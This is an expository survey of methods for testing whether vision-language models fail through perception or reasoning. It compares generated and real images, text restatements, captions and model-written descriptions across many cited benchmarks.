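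*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, uses generated images for its picture questions. Its creators concluded from a validation that such images can fairly replace real ones for measuring performance, but they warn that a generator may draw a generic version of an object instead of the one specific to a region. For tool use, the corresponding risk is that the generator draws the usual, undamaged version of an object.

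Model rankings seem to change less than scores between generated and real images. Perrault and colleagues compared 22 models on three matched questions about rendered and real pictures and found rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.79. In 2024, *HaloQuest* reported a correlation of 0.97 between performance on generated and real images.

But a stable ranking isn't enough for the experiments in this field, which often subtract an image score from a text score. Suppose a model scores 80% with text, 70% with photographs and 60% with generated pictures. The modality gap is 10 points with photographs and 20 with generated pictures. If every model lost the same 10 points with generated pictures, the ranking would stay the same, but every modality gap would be 10 points too large.

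Most of these studies also concern counting, culture or street scenes. A question in *RealityBench* about how badly a car is damaged comes closest to the attributes in tool-use tasks, and its ranking carried over least well of the three. There is little reason yet to assume that a generated crack is as hard to detect as a real one.

### Pictures from a model's own family

A model might also do better on pictures from a generator made by the same company, for instance because the two learned from similar data. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, checked this on crowded scenes that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated. On questions about the attributes of one object among many similar ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.7%, GPT-5 scored 49.7%, and two open models scored 45.1% and 47.9%.

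This shows that Gemini didn't dominate on its own pictures, but it could still have had an advantage. Perhaps it would have scored 40% on pictures from another generator while GPT-5 stayed at 49.7%. To find out, one needs two models, A and B, and pictures of the same scenes from the generators of both families:

own-family effect = (A on A's pictures − A on B's pictures) − (B on A's pictures − B on B's pictures)

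The subtraction removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets that is the same for everyone. Mundra and colleagues also found an anomaly in newer Gemini models' results on the generated images. They tried shuffling the answer options and changing the wrong answers, but neither explained the anomaly, and they leave its cause open.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) comes closer to the full comparison because its altered pictures of familiar things come from several sources. GPT and Gemini models showed no substantial advantage on images from their own families. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual answer instead of the correct one for every altered image from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a small advantage could not have shown up in its results on those images.

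The same question arises when a model checks the pictures. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), GPT-4o rated images from OpenAI's generator about as highly as the average judge did, and Gemini rated images from Google's generator lower than the average judge did. These results are mildly reassuring about favouritism, but they concern the realism of added fog, rain, snow and darkness, not whether a model can verify a detail such as a cracked handle.

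### A checklist for an image set

The most useful check is to have people rate the attributes without seeing the prompt. Someone who has just read "a pool noodle broken in half" will tend to find the break, even if it is faint. Perrault and colleagues similarly hid their software's results from human raters when testing how well it identified acceptable pictures. The robot-safety benchmark ASIMOV-2.0 also uses human raters.

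1. Before generating anything, list the facts each picture must show and the objects it must not contain. Include the attributes that make each distractor fail.
2. Keep the unwanted objects out of the image prompt, and look for them in the finished picture.
3. Inspect the picture for physical nonsense. Mundra and colleagues rejected images in which leaves hung in the air or a table leg passed through a chair.
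4. Ask at least three people about each decisive attribute, without showing them the prompt, the task or the answer. "Is the noodle in one piece, in several pieces, or can't you tell?" is better than "Is the noodle broken?", which suggests an answer.
5. Let their answers decide what happens next. If most give the intended answer, the fact can stay in the picture. If most can't tell, put it in the text or redraw the picture. If most give a different answer, redraw it, because adding a sentence would only create a contradiction.
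6. Show the picture and the task to other people and ask for every object that would work. This catches both extra objects and distractors that are better than intended.
7. Show the scene without the task and ask which object stands out.
8. Record how many pictures failed and why. Throwing out every unclear picture also throws out hard but fair ones, so the remaining set may overstate how well models see.
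9. Repeat part of the test with a second generator, as *VIGNETTE* (2025) does for a study of social bias, and rebuild a few scenes with real objects if possible.

For a large set, people may have to rate a random sample of the pictures. Even if a sample of 100 contains no errors, the error rate in the full set could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 230 wrong pictures in a set of 7,651.

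## Replacing the picture with a written description

One way to find out why a model fails on a well-checked picture is to replace the picture with a written description. If the model then succeeds, perception was probably part of the problem. If it still fails when the description contains every fact in the picture, better vision alone would not have helped. This inference is less secure than it looks, because a written description does more than remove the need to see.

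### Four conditions

The pool problem needs some adjustment before a model can attempt it without a picture, since the model has to know which tools it may choose from. Suppose that every version includes this text:

> Debris is lying at the bottom of a deep pool. The skimmer can't reach it, and the goggles leak. Which object would you use to lengthen the skimmer: the tongs, the goggles or the pool noodle?

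The four conditions differ in what comes with it:

| Condition | What the model also gets | What it no longer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image alone | The scene image, with the noodle in two halves | (nothing removed) |
| Image plus attribute | The scene image and the sentence "The noodle is in two separate pieces" | Notice the break |
| Text restatement | "Beside the pool are long tongs, a skimmer with a short handle, a pair of goggles and a foam noodle in two separate pieces" | Look at anything |
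| No-image baseline | Nothing | Look at anything, but it also lacks the facts |

Because the shared text names the tools, this test doesn't cover recognising them. But naming them makes the answer easy to mark and the no-image score informative. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but models don't guess at random. A noodle slides over a handle, so a model with no evidence of the break may choose the noodle nearly every time. That would make the test better, because a model would rarely answer correctly without the decisive fact.

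Over a large set of such problems, the four scores form a pattern. These are invented:

| Invented model | Image alone | Image plus attribute | Text restatement | No image | Most natural explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 50% | 88% | 90% | 33% | It misses the attribute in the picture |
| H | 50% | 53% | 55% | 33% | It can't use the facts even when it has them |
| J | 50% | 55% | 90% | 33% | Something about having a picture gets in the way |
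| K | 80% | 82% | 84% | 78% | The problems hardly need the picture |

G and J both go from 50% with the image to 90% with the text, so an evaluator who ran only those two versions couldn't tell them apart. Stating the attribute beside the picture separates them, because it helps G a great deal and J very little. A missed attribute therefore can't be J's main problem. J may be misreading something else in the scene, such as the length of the tongs, or it may reason less carefully whenever there is a picture.

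Another useful version combines the picture with the full restatement. CrossMath, a 2026 benchmark, presents each problem as text, as an image, and as both together. If J did badly even with both, the picture would be hurting its performance despite being redundant.

### What models can do with no picture

Researchers were answering questions about pictures from language alone well before the current models. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to PICa and Img2LLM, two systems that turned an image into a caption and passed it to a text-only language model, with competitive results. Later audits gave models neither the image nor a caption. One of them, MMStar, found that models could still answer about half the questions in six popular benchmarks. MMMU-Pro then filtered such questions out of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems.

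Fu and colleagues ran their own no-image baseline with eight open models on nine benchmarks. Here are four of the average scores:

| Benchmark | Typical task | With image | Without image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region of a photograph | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| CountBench | Count the headsets | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| CLEVR | Name the shape of the small yellow object | 88.8% | 38.2% |
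| MMMU | Work out a unit cost from a table | 46.5% | 42.7% |

CLEVR's no-image score is high partly because many of its questions have only a few possible answers. On MMMU, the images add less than four points. The models may still use the pictures more than this small gain suggests, because two averages can be close even when the correct answers come from different questions. For example, the pictures might help a model answer 15 questions in 100 that it would otherwise get wrong, but cause it to miss 11 that it would otherwise get right. Checking for this requires comparing the results question by question.

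Removing the image can also leave a model with a question about something it can't see. Some models refuse to answer, and others make up what the picture shows. Fu and colleagues cite the MIRAGE study, where a leading model scored highest on a set of chest X-ray questions without seeing any X-rays. In their own experiment, they tested models with no image, a blank white image and an image of random noise, and for some measures they averaged the results across all three.

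Screening out questions that can be answered without the images helps, but the remaining set can still have a text-only baseline well above chance. For *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of middle-school mathematics, human judges kept 376 problems in which the text alone didn't settle the answer. In *M³-Verse*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of videos that show a room before and after something in it changes. They used a language model to discard questions that didn't need the videos, but the text-only model Qwen3-14B still scored 34.4% without them, against 24.1% for random guessing. InternVL3.5-8B, which did get the videos, scored 34.8%, so comparing it only with chance would probably overstate how much it learned from them.

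Including a picture can even lower a model's score. In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues gave models university-level mathematics problems with and without their figures, and Qwen3-VL did better without them. Such a model may know how to solve a problem but fail to use that knowledge when an image is present, which is a different fault from failing to read the image.

### Captions in place of pictures

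The no-image baseline removes the facts shown in the image as well as the image itself. To keep those facts, Fu and colleagues replaced each image with a caption written by InternVL3-14B and gave the same captions to all eight models. In roughly a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image.

The most striking case is InternVL3.5-30B on MMMU. Its published ratios work out to about 45% with the image, 57% with the caption and 48% with neither. The caption contained information the model could use, but the model didn't get the same benefit from the picture. Many of MMMU's pictures contain tables and other text, which a caption can copy. Captions were a poorer substitute on CLEVR, where the questions are about the shapes and positions of objects.

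In one CLEVR example, a small yellow cube is partly hidden behind another cube. Given the image, the model correctly answers that the object is a cube. The caption describes it as mostly hidden and apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and given only the caption, the model answers that it is a cylinder. The model reasoned sensibly from a false description, so the error is the captioner's. Similarly, a caption that left out the break in the noodle would make the pool problem unsolvable, even if the picture showed the break clearly. A low score with captions is therefore weak evidence that the pictures contain something words can't express.

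Wei and colleagues used a more elaborate substitute, which they call a text-oracle probe. The model divides each video into short clips and writes a caption for each clip, with its start and end times. It then condenses each video's captions into one summary and answers the question from the two summaries, without the videos. The model under test writes the text itself, so the text may contain errors despite the name "oracle".

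Answering from summaries raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by more than 7 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by more than 4. InternVL3.5-8B gained nearly 9 points on questions that compare the two videos, while its score on questions about a single video hardly changed. Wei and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder captures the changes, but that these small cues get lost among a huge number of visual tokens.

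The conclusion about the encoder seems mostly right, because a model can't reliably write down details that never reached it. The explanation for the loss is less certain. Captioning clip by clip lets the model process the video in short segments and write at length before it answers. In the ordinary test, the model processed the whole video at once with its thinking mode off. Either difference could produce a gain even if text had no advantage over visual tokens.

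Wei and colleagues also passed the descriptions to separate text-only models. Larger ones did better, and at 32 billion parameters they overtook the original model. Reasoning ability therefore limited the score even after the facts were in writing. People score about 90% on this benchmark, and InternVL3.5-8B is still far below that after a gain of 7 points.

### Keeping the picture and adding facts

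Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, kept the picture and varied the text beside it. They showed GPT-5.5 four computer-rendered scenes. Each has a ball near the top of a wooden ramp and a tower of blocks, a wall of jelly, two walls of jelly or a cup of water at the bottom. The model had to describe how everything would move and where it would end up. A physics simulator supplied the reference outcomes.

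The shortest prompt contained only this request. A longer one named the objects. The fullest one added that the ball was aluminium, started from rest, rolled down the ramp and hit the target, and it mentioned the water in the cup. Thorpe and colleagues ran each prompt five times. They also hid the image filenames, because a name such as "cup_water" would have revealed a physical fact.

When the prompt contained little text, the model sometimes misunderstood the scene. It predicted that the ball would miss the cup, that nobody would release the ball, or that objects would slide off the table because of the camera angle. The fullest prompt removed many of these errors, but other errors remained. In the simulator, the single jelly wall toppled forward because the ball struck it below its centre of mass, but the model often predicted that the wall would deform or slide. The cup tipped over and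 spilled in the simulator, but the model often said only that it might.

The fullest prompt describes the picture and also states that the ball hits the target. A model given this prompt can predict a hit without working out the ball's path, so the improvement is little evidence of whether it could work out the path itself. The experiment therefore doesn't support classing the errors that disappeared as failures of perception and the ones that remained as failures of reasoning.

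Some of the remaining errors may come from missing facts. The two jelly walls slid without toppling because the table had low friction, which the description of the fullest prompt doesn't mention. A physicist with the same picture and text might also answer that the walls could slide or topple. Thorpe and colleagues stress that steel, wooden and aluminium balls can look nearly identical but hit with different force. They describe the errors without counting them, so we can't tell how many were justified hedges. A fuller test would state the friction, the masses and the stiffness of the jelly, and run the same text with and without the picture.

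### What a description gives away

The writer of a description chooses which attributes to mention, so the model no longer has to notice that the noodle's condition matters. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) measured how large this effect can be in a text-only experiment, where models had to predict the outcome of a player's move on a board. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 22.0% of the time when given the whole board, and 97.3% of the time when a sentence also stated what was in the two cells ahead of the player. The sentence added no new facts, because the board already included both cells. If the experiment had compared a picture of the board with the sentence, readers could easily have blamed the whole difference on vision.

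A written description also settles questions that the picture leaves open. A crack in a tool handle might appear as a thin dark line that could also be a scratch, a seam in the plastic or a hair. Whoever writes "the handle is cracked" has already decided which it is. A model shown the picture could overlook the line, or detect it and mistake it for a scratch. These are different errors, and the description removes the chance of making either.

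The adjectives may suggest the answer. "Long" is a hint, and a reader used to puzzles will suspect that "broken" and "leaky" mark the wrong choices. A tester can check for this by replacing the nouns with invented words, so that the choice is between a long fep, a leaky wug and a dax broken in half, and asking which would help to reach something far away. If a model still picks the right one, it can solve the text version without knowing anything about tongs or foam.

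The descriptions of the other objects can help too. In *CreativityBench*, where all the information is in text, models did better when the wrong objects had properties similar to the right one's. Qian and colleagues, who had expected such tasks to be harder, suggest that several objects with related properties draw attention to the kind of use the task requires. A careful restatement that mentions the rigidity of three different tools might accidentally give the same hint.

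### When the text is the harder version

A restatement can also put the text version at a disadvantage. People who attempted *CreativityBench* from written descriptions found the right object in 45.0% of tasks, but the right object and part in only 14.6%. The benchmark records about 108 attributes per object on average, and its tasks have 4 to 13 objects, so a complete description would list roughly 430 to 1,400 attributes. The participants got a compact version, but even that must have been a lot to keep in mind.

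Memory may not be the whole explanation. If it were, people should have done much worse with more objects, but Qian and colleagues found that the number of objects made relatively little difference, though with only 100 tasks they could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also reviewed the intended answers and rated them 3.58 out of 5 on average for how convincing they were, so some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable disagreements. The participants did not see pictures of the same objects, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from having to read.

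The layout of the text also affects the comparison. In another part of *Lost in the Grid*, models had to read the contents of a marked cell. The text version put the mark in a separate grid, so a model had to line up two grids to find the cell. Qwen3-VL-32B read 62.1% of the cells correctly from images and only 27.5% from text. With the mark in the board itself, its text score rose to 85.8%. The same model therefore looks either 35 points better with images or 24 points worse, depending on how the text is formatted.

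Wei and colleagues found something similar when they skipped the summary and gave the model all the clip captions. Its answers got worse, even though the captions contained at least as much information.

### Reading the words without doing the working

Most of these problems disappear if the picture is just an image of the text. The wording is then the same in both versions, so neither can be more selective or more suggestive than the other. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading, Not Thinking* with seven models and seven benchmarks. For five benchmarks they printed the questions in black on a white image, and for the other two they used pages from scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia.

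The models also had to transcribe the image. In one condition, they transcribed it and solved the problem in a single response. In another, they only transcribed it, and then received their own transcripts as new text problems. A model that can solve the problem from its transcript must have read the important words.

These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems:

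| Model | Text | Image of the text | Own transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has a modality gap of 63 points, even though it can read the problems almost perfectly. Sun and colleagues favour the explanation that it skips the working when given an image. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text but 32 for images, which is little more than enough for an answer. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) makes the same comparison between extracted text and images, and uses the term "reasoning-access gap" for the loss that remains when a model has evidently read the problem.

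The results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B support this explanation even though the table shows no gap for that model. It scored 94.9% when the image contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem stayed in the image. The model could read such problems from an image in the first case, so poor reading is very unlikely to have caused the drop. The last column also gives a reason for caution about the method, because GPT-5.2 had no trouble with the images but lost 28 points when it worked from its own transcripts.

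Sun and colleagues classified 5,245 errors, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed, with people reviewing each change. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text, while the shares of reasoning errors and errors of factual recall hardly changed. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact. That seems too strong, because if a model makes more errors overall, a constant share means it makes more errors of that kind too.

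Their training experiment is more convincing. They took Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct solutions to the text problems, paired them with images of those problems, and trained the model to produce the same working from the images. They trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The image score rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, so the encoder's output must already have been good enough. Oddly, training only the encoder also worked fairly well, raising the score to 85.3%. Perhaps the altered visual tokens looked more like text to the language model, and so prompted it to show its working.

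If short reasoning causes much of the gap, models that reason at length by default should have smaller gaps. *TokenSwap* (2026), which compares text questions with versions that mix text and images, found that reasoning models had an average gap of about 10 points, while other models often had gaps above 15. But reasoning models may also have better vision, so this result only modestly supports that explanation.

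Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the images. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points. Handwriting was the worst, although the two models they checked misread at most about 6% of handwritten words. They concede that even with a low error rate, a few mistakes can matter, such as a misread number or operator. On real documents the gap was often small and sometimes reversed. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% of questions about scientific papers from images of the pages and 51.9% from the text. The gap doesn't simply follow a model's general ability either. On another set of mathematics problems, *VisTIRA* (2026) found a gap of 6 points for GPT-5 and only 1 to 2 points for two small Qwen3-VL models, though it tested the small models on fewer problems.

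For tool-use tasks, the largest limitation is that reading printed words doesn't test whether a model can interpret a scene. A model that reads "two pieces" from an image doesn't have to judge whether a pictured pool noodle is in two pieces. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turns GSM8K's problems into series of drawn scenes, where a model has to count objects, read signs and work out what has happened between one picture and the next. Of 34 models, 27 exceeded 90% on the text problems, but the best score on the scenes was 59.1%, by Gemini 3 Pro. By contrast, GPT-5.2 did no worse when Sun's team printed GSM8K's problems as images. Unclear drawings may explain some of the gap between text and scenes, but a drop of more than 30 points for the best model suggests that strong models have real trouble interpreting pictures of objects, even if they have none reading text in images.

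### Making the comparison fairer

Several of these faults have plausible repairs. An evaluator can describe every object at about the same length, and include attributes that don't matter:

> The steel tongs have scalloped jaws and are as long as the skimmer's handle. The skimmer has a blue frame and a white handle as long as an arm. The goggles have tinted lenses, a black strap and a frame with faint scratches. The orange foam noodle is in two pieces, each as long as a forearm.

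The description no longer contains an adjective that points to the answer, so the reader has to compare lengths. It is still more definite than the picture, where a viewer would have to estimate those lengths. It could also grow too long. *CreativityBench* describes every part under the same headings, relevant or not, and its human scores show how this can affect readers. None of the studies here compared a balanced description like this with both a selective one and the picture. The closest is the board experiment in *Lost in the Grid*, where the full description and the pointed one produced very different scores.

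The person or model that writes the description can also work without knowing the question. Fu and colleagues gave all eight models they tested the same captions, written by one of the eight, InternVL3-14B, so only that model could benefit from its own style of description. They didn't measure what difference the question would have made. To measure it, the captioner could describe each picture twice, once before reading the question and once after. The increase in score would show how much it helps to know what to look for. With generated scenes, the captioner should work from the finished picture, not the image prompt.

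*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2026) did more to equalise the reasoning by encouraging models to work step by step, with consistent instructions for text, images and mixtures of the two. It also tested separately whether models could read the images. The answers still differed between formats. Models may do different amounts of reasoning under the same instruction, so evaluators should also record the length of the responses.

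In experiments by Sun and colleagues, asking for a transcript and a solution in one response raised Pixtral-12B's score on images of GSM8K problems from 8.1% to 75.9% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.5% to 77.9%. Pixtral had scored only 3.8% on the ordinary text version, with responses that averaged 115 characters. So the text score can also be far below what a model can work out, and subtracting the 8.1% image score from it would have suggested that Pixtral reasons slightly better with pictures.

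An evaluator can catch many of these problems by writing three or four accurate descriptions of each scene, which vary in detail and in the order of objects, and testing the model on all of them before comparing text with pictures. If the model's score varies by 20 points between equally accurate descriptions, a modality gap of 10 points is no evidence of a failure of perception.

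## Making the model describe the picture before it reasons

When an evaluator writes the description, the test can show how a model uses the facts, but not whether it could have found them itself. In an own-description test, the model writes the description, as it did for the captioned videos and transcribed word problems in the previous section.

### How the test works

For the pool problem, the model first gets the scene image and a request to describe it. The evaluator then withdraws the image and starts a new conversation, so that only the description remains. In the new conversation, the same model reads its description and answers the question of which object would lengthen the skimmer. The evaluator also asks the question with the image in the ordinary way, which gives four possible outcomes:

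| Answer from the picture | Answer from its own description | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | The model found the facts and used them |
| Right | Wrong | Something it used in the picture didn't get into the description |
| Wrong | Right | It could report the facts but didn't use them, or the description did some of the reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | It missed the facts, couldn't express them or couldn't reason from them |

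The last row is the least informative, but a stronger text-only model can help separate the cases it covers. If that model reads the same description and chooses the tongs, the description contained enough information and the first model failed to use it. If the stronger model also fails, the description probably lacks needed information.

In *Prism*, Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) used an early form of this method. They had 15 vision-language models describe pictures and gave all the descriptions to the same text-only reasoner, GPT-3.5, so that differences in score came from the descriptions. If GPT-3.5 declined to answer because a description contained too little information, they counted this as a failure of perception. Most of the small models scored higher with GPT-3.5 doing the reasoning than alone, which suggests that weak reasoning had limited their scores. When GPT-4o both described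 the pictures and reasoned from the descriptions, it scored 61%, compared with 61.6% when it answered directly from the pictures.

A stronger reasoner can succeed by luck, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, count its success only if it can also solve the problem from the original picture.

### With or without sight of the question

A model that doesn't know the question has to guess which details will matter. It might describe the noodle as orange and never mention the break. A model that knows the question can look for lengths and damage, but it can also start answering:

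> The noodle is broken and can't extend the skimmer, but the tongs could grip its handle.

If a description contains the answer, whoever reads it only has to copy the conclusion. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) call this answer shortcutting in *Seeing with You*. They encountered it while training a model to write descriptions for a second role, the solver. They had a language model check each description for the answer and gave no reward for descriptions that contained it. Such a checker can catch "use the tongs", but it might well miss a hint like "the tongs look long and sturdy".

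A wrong answer can also distort the description. If a model has already chosen the noodle as its answer, it may write "a long foam noodle" and leave out the break. The false description then results from bad reasoning, but the test would count it as a failure of perception.

As a compromise, *Prism* has the text-only reasoner read the question and write an instruction about what to look for. The describing model receives this instruction along with a general request. For the pool, the instruction could be to give the length and condition of every object. Adding these instructions to the general request raised the scores of all 15 models by 0.6 to 6.1 points.

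Descriptions written without the question may lose less information than one would expect. Yang and colleagues tested four models on 17 benchmarks and found that answering from such descriptions lowered each model's average score by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. They also report a strong correlation between the two sets of scores (R² = 0.97), but this is weaker evidence, because some benchmarks are much easier than others however the model gets its facts, and that alone would produce a high correlation.

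### Puzzles described one picture at a time

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) applied the idea to abstract puzzles. The puzzles resemble those of ARC, a well-known test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Mini-ARC uses small coloured grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver identifies what one set of line drawings has in common that another set lacks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

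The model described each picture separately. If it had received the "before" and "after" grids together, it might have written that the green block had rotated, which would have revealed part of the rule.

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures alone | With its own descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

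LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, improved to 82.5% on ACRE when it was given GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures. GPT-4o scored 93.0% from the pictures alone, so the better descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

The team also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each error to one of four steps: perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the test case and applying the rule. Adding the two perception steps together, and the two reasoning steps, gives these counts:

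| Puzzles checked | Pictures alone: perception errors | Pictures alone: reasoning errors | With descriptions: perception errors | With descriptions: reasoning errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 from Mini-ARC | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| 100 from Bongard-LOGO | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 50 from ACRE | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

With pictures alone, 103 of the 120 errors were perception errors. Wang and colleagues report the share as roughly 80% and conclude that perception is the main limit on performance on these puzzles.

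The share of errors attributed to perception is probably higher than the share that better perception would fix, because each error was assigned to the earliest step that went wrong. On Mini-ARC, descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but the total fell by only 7 because reasoning errors rose by 8. Evidently, many of the puzzles also posed a reasoning difficulty that the perception errors had hidden.

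The experiment is also looser than a strict own-description test because its second stage, as formally defined, adds the descriptions but keeps the pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that any gain must come from easier perception, since the rule is still just as hard to infer. But writing the descriptions also gives the model more text to work with, which may help it reason, and Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes skip intermediate reasoning steps when a problem is given as an image.

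### Chemistry and biology diagrams

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, reached a different verdict from 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions taken from Indian school materials. They tested each question in five forms: the picture with a typed question, the question alone, the question printed on the picture, the picture with expert notes, and the model's own description without the picture. Their controls included a version with both the description and the picture, and one in which the model reasoned step by step before answering. Here are some of the chemistry scores:

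| Model | Picture | Own description | Description and picture | Picture, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 69.4% | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.3% | 58.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.4% | 38.9% | 28.9% | 29.4% |

All the open models scored higher when they answered from their own descriptions than from the pictures, by an average of 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that these models can extract the visual facts but lose them when they reason from the picture. The gain was larger on questions that need several steps (9.8 points) than on simple recall (5.1), which fits that explanation. The three closed models gained less than a point. All three gained exactly 0.8 points in chemistry, which is odd enough that those gains should be measured again.

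The weakness of the describing step is that the model sees the question when it writes its description, although the prompt tells it not to answer. In one of the worked examples, the question asks which functional group (a set of atoms that gives a molecule its typical reactions) is circled in a diagram. The example description states that the circle highlights a hydroxyl group, which is accurate but also answers the question. For a question like this, a correct reply based on the description is not evidence that the model can reason.

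The control that gives the model both the description and the picture doesn't rule out the possibility that the description contained the answer. InternVL3-8B scored 58.7% from its description alone and only 51.4% when it also had the picture. Any answer in the description was still available in the second case, but the model may have ignored it. Miao and colleagues found that a solver given both too early in training tended to ignore the description and work from the picture. The control does show that an extra round of processing isn't enough to produce the gain.

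*DISSECT* doesn't test descriptions written without seeing the question, and doing so would settle much of this. Yang and colleagues found small losses with such descriptions, which suggests that some of the gain in *DISSECT* came from knowing the question, though the two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models.

### Checking the description and the answer separately

An evaluator can also grade the description itself. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) did this for 209 of its 1,391 IQ-style puzzles. The model described the puzzle, reasoned and answered in a single response, with the picture and the question in view throughout. GPT-5.2 then checked the description against the picture and a human-verified reference description. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions.

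| Model | Right answers | Right descriptions | Right answers after a right description | Right answers after a wrong description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues publish the first three columns of scores and emphasise that even the strongest models answer 9–12% of the correctly described puzzles wrongly. The last column can be calculated from these if the overall scores come from the same responses. It suggests that, for the two newest models, whether the description was correct made practically no difference to the answer. Claude Opus 5 gave the right answer after 27 of its 30 wrong descriptions, while GPT-4o rarely recovers from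 a wrong one.

These models may solve the puzzle before they write the description, a possibility that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raise. Or the judge may have rejected descriptions for errors that didn't affect the solution. Either way, a wrong description from one of these models is poor evidence that misperception caused a wrong answer. Removing the picture after the model describes it would at least force the model to rely on what it wrote.

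### Why the verdicts differ

In both the puzzle study and *DISSECT*, models did better with the help of their own descriptions, but the two teams interpreted this in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues take the gain as evidence that perception was the obstacle, while Kukreja and colleagues take it as evidence that perception was good enough, because the model wrote the helpful description itself. The teams disagree partly about what counts as perception. Kukreja and colleagues are right if it means what a model can report when told to look, but if it means what the model registers while trying to solve the whole problem, the gain could well come from better perception.

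The tasks explain some of the difference. An ARC-style puzzle contains several pictures, so describing them one at a time lets the model focus on each. A *DISSECT* question usually has one diagram, with many parts that have standard names. The puzzles' rules are also fairly simple once the solver has recognised the shapes, whereas a chemistry question may require knowledge that no description of the diagram would supply.

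But the diagnosis can differ between models on the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues counted how many errors a model corrected when given a better description of the picture, and how many a stronger reasoner corrected when given the model's own description. On MME, a broad test of visual abilities, the stronger reasoner helped two Qwen models more, while better descriptions helped Gemma-3-27B much more. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, better descriptions helped all four models more. However, the method favours perception as the explanation, because a better description had up to four chances to correct each error and the stronger reasoner had only two.

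The share of failures attributed to reasoning also depends on how evaluators check for errors. A February 2026 version of *VRIQ* used separate questions about perception and reasoning, and attributed only 1% of failures to reasoning alone. The published percentages from the later check of descriptions imply that 18 of GPT-4o's 32 wrong answers followed a correct description. The later check covers fewer kinds of puzzle, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

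*See, Think, Use* (2026) gives a narrower account of when models lose facts they have perceived. Across two model families and six datasets, answers generally followed what the model itself had perceived, except when a picture contradicted a common expectation, as with the blue banana from the first section. Asking the model to mark the relevant objects before answering corrected this, as long as it marked them correctly.

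### The blindfolded reasoner

In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the test to train a model. The model writes its visual observations in separately marked passages between its reasoning steps. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then receives the question and these passages, but not the picture. If this "blindfolded reasoner" gets the right answer, the observations were sufficient and the model being trained earns a reward for perception.

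To check the method, three people judged whether each of 979 sets of observations contained enough to deduce the correct answer. The reasoner agreed with the majority in 86% of cases:

| | People: sufficient | People: insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoner succeeded | 550 | 44 |
| Reasoner failed | 90 | 295 |

In the 90 cases, the observations were good but the reasoner failed to use them. These cases make up 23% of its 385 failures, so almost a quarter of the "bad seeing" verdicts were wrong according to the human annotators. The annotators may have been generous, because they saw the correct answer, and it is easier to judge a text sufficient when you know the answer it should lead to.

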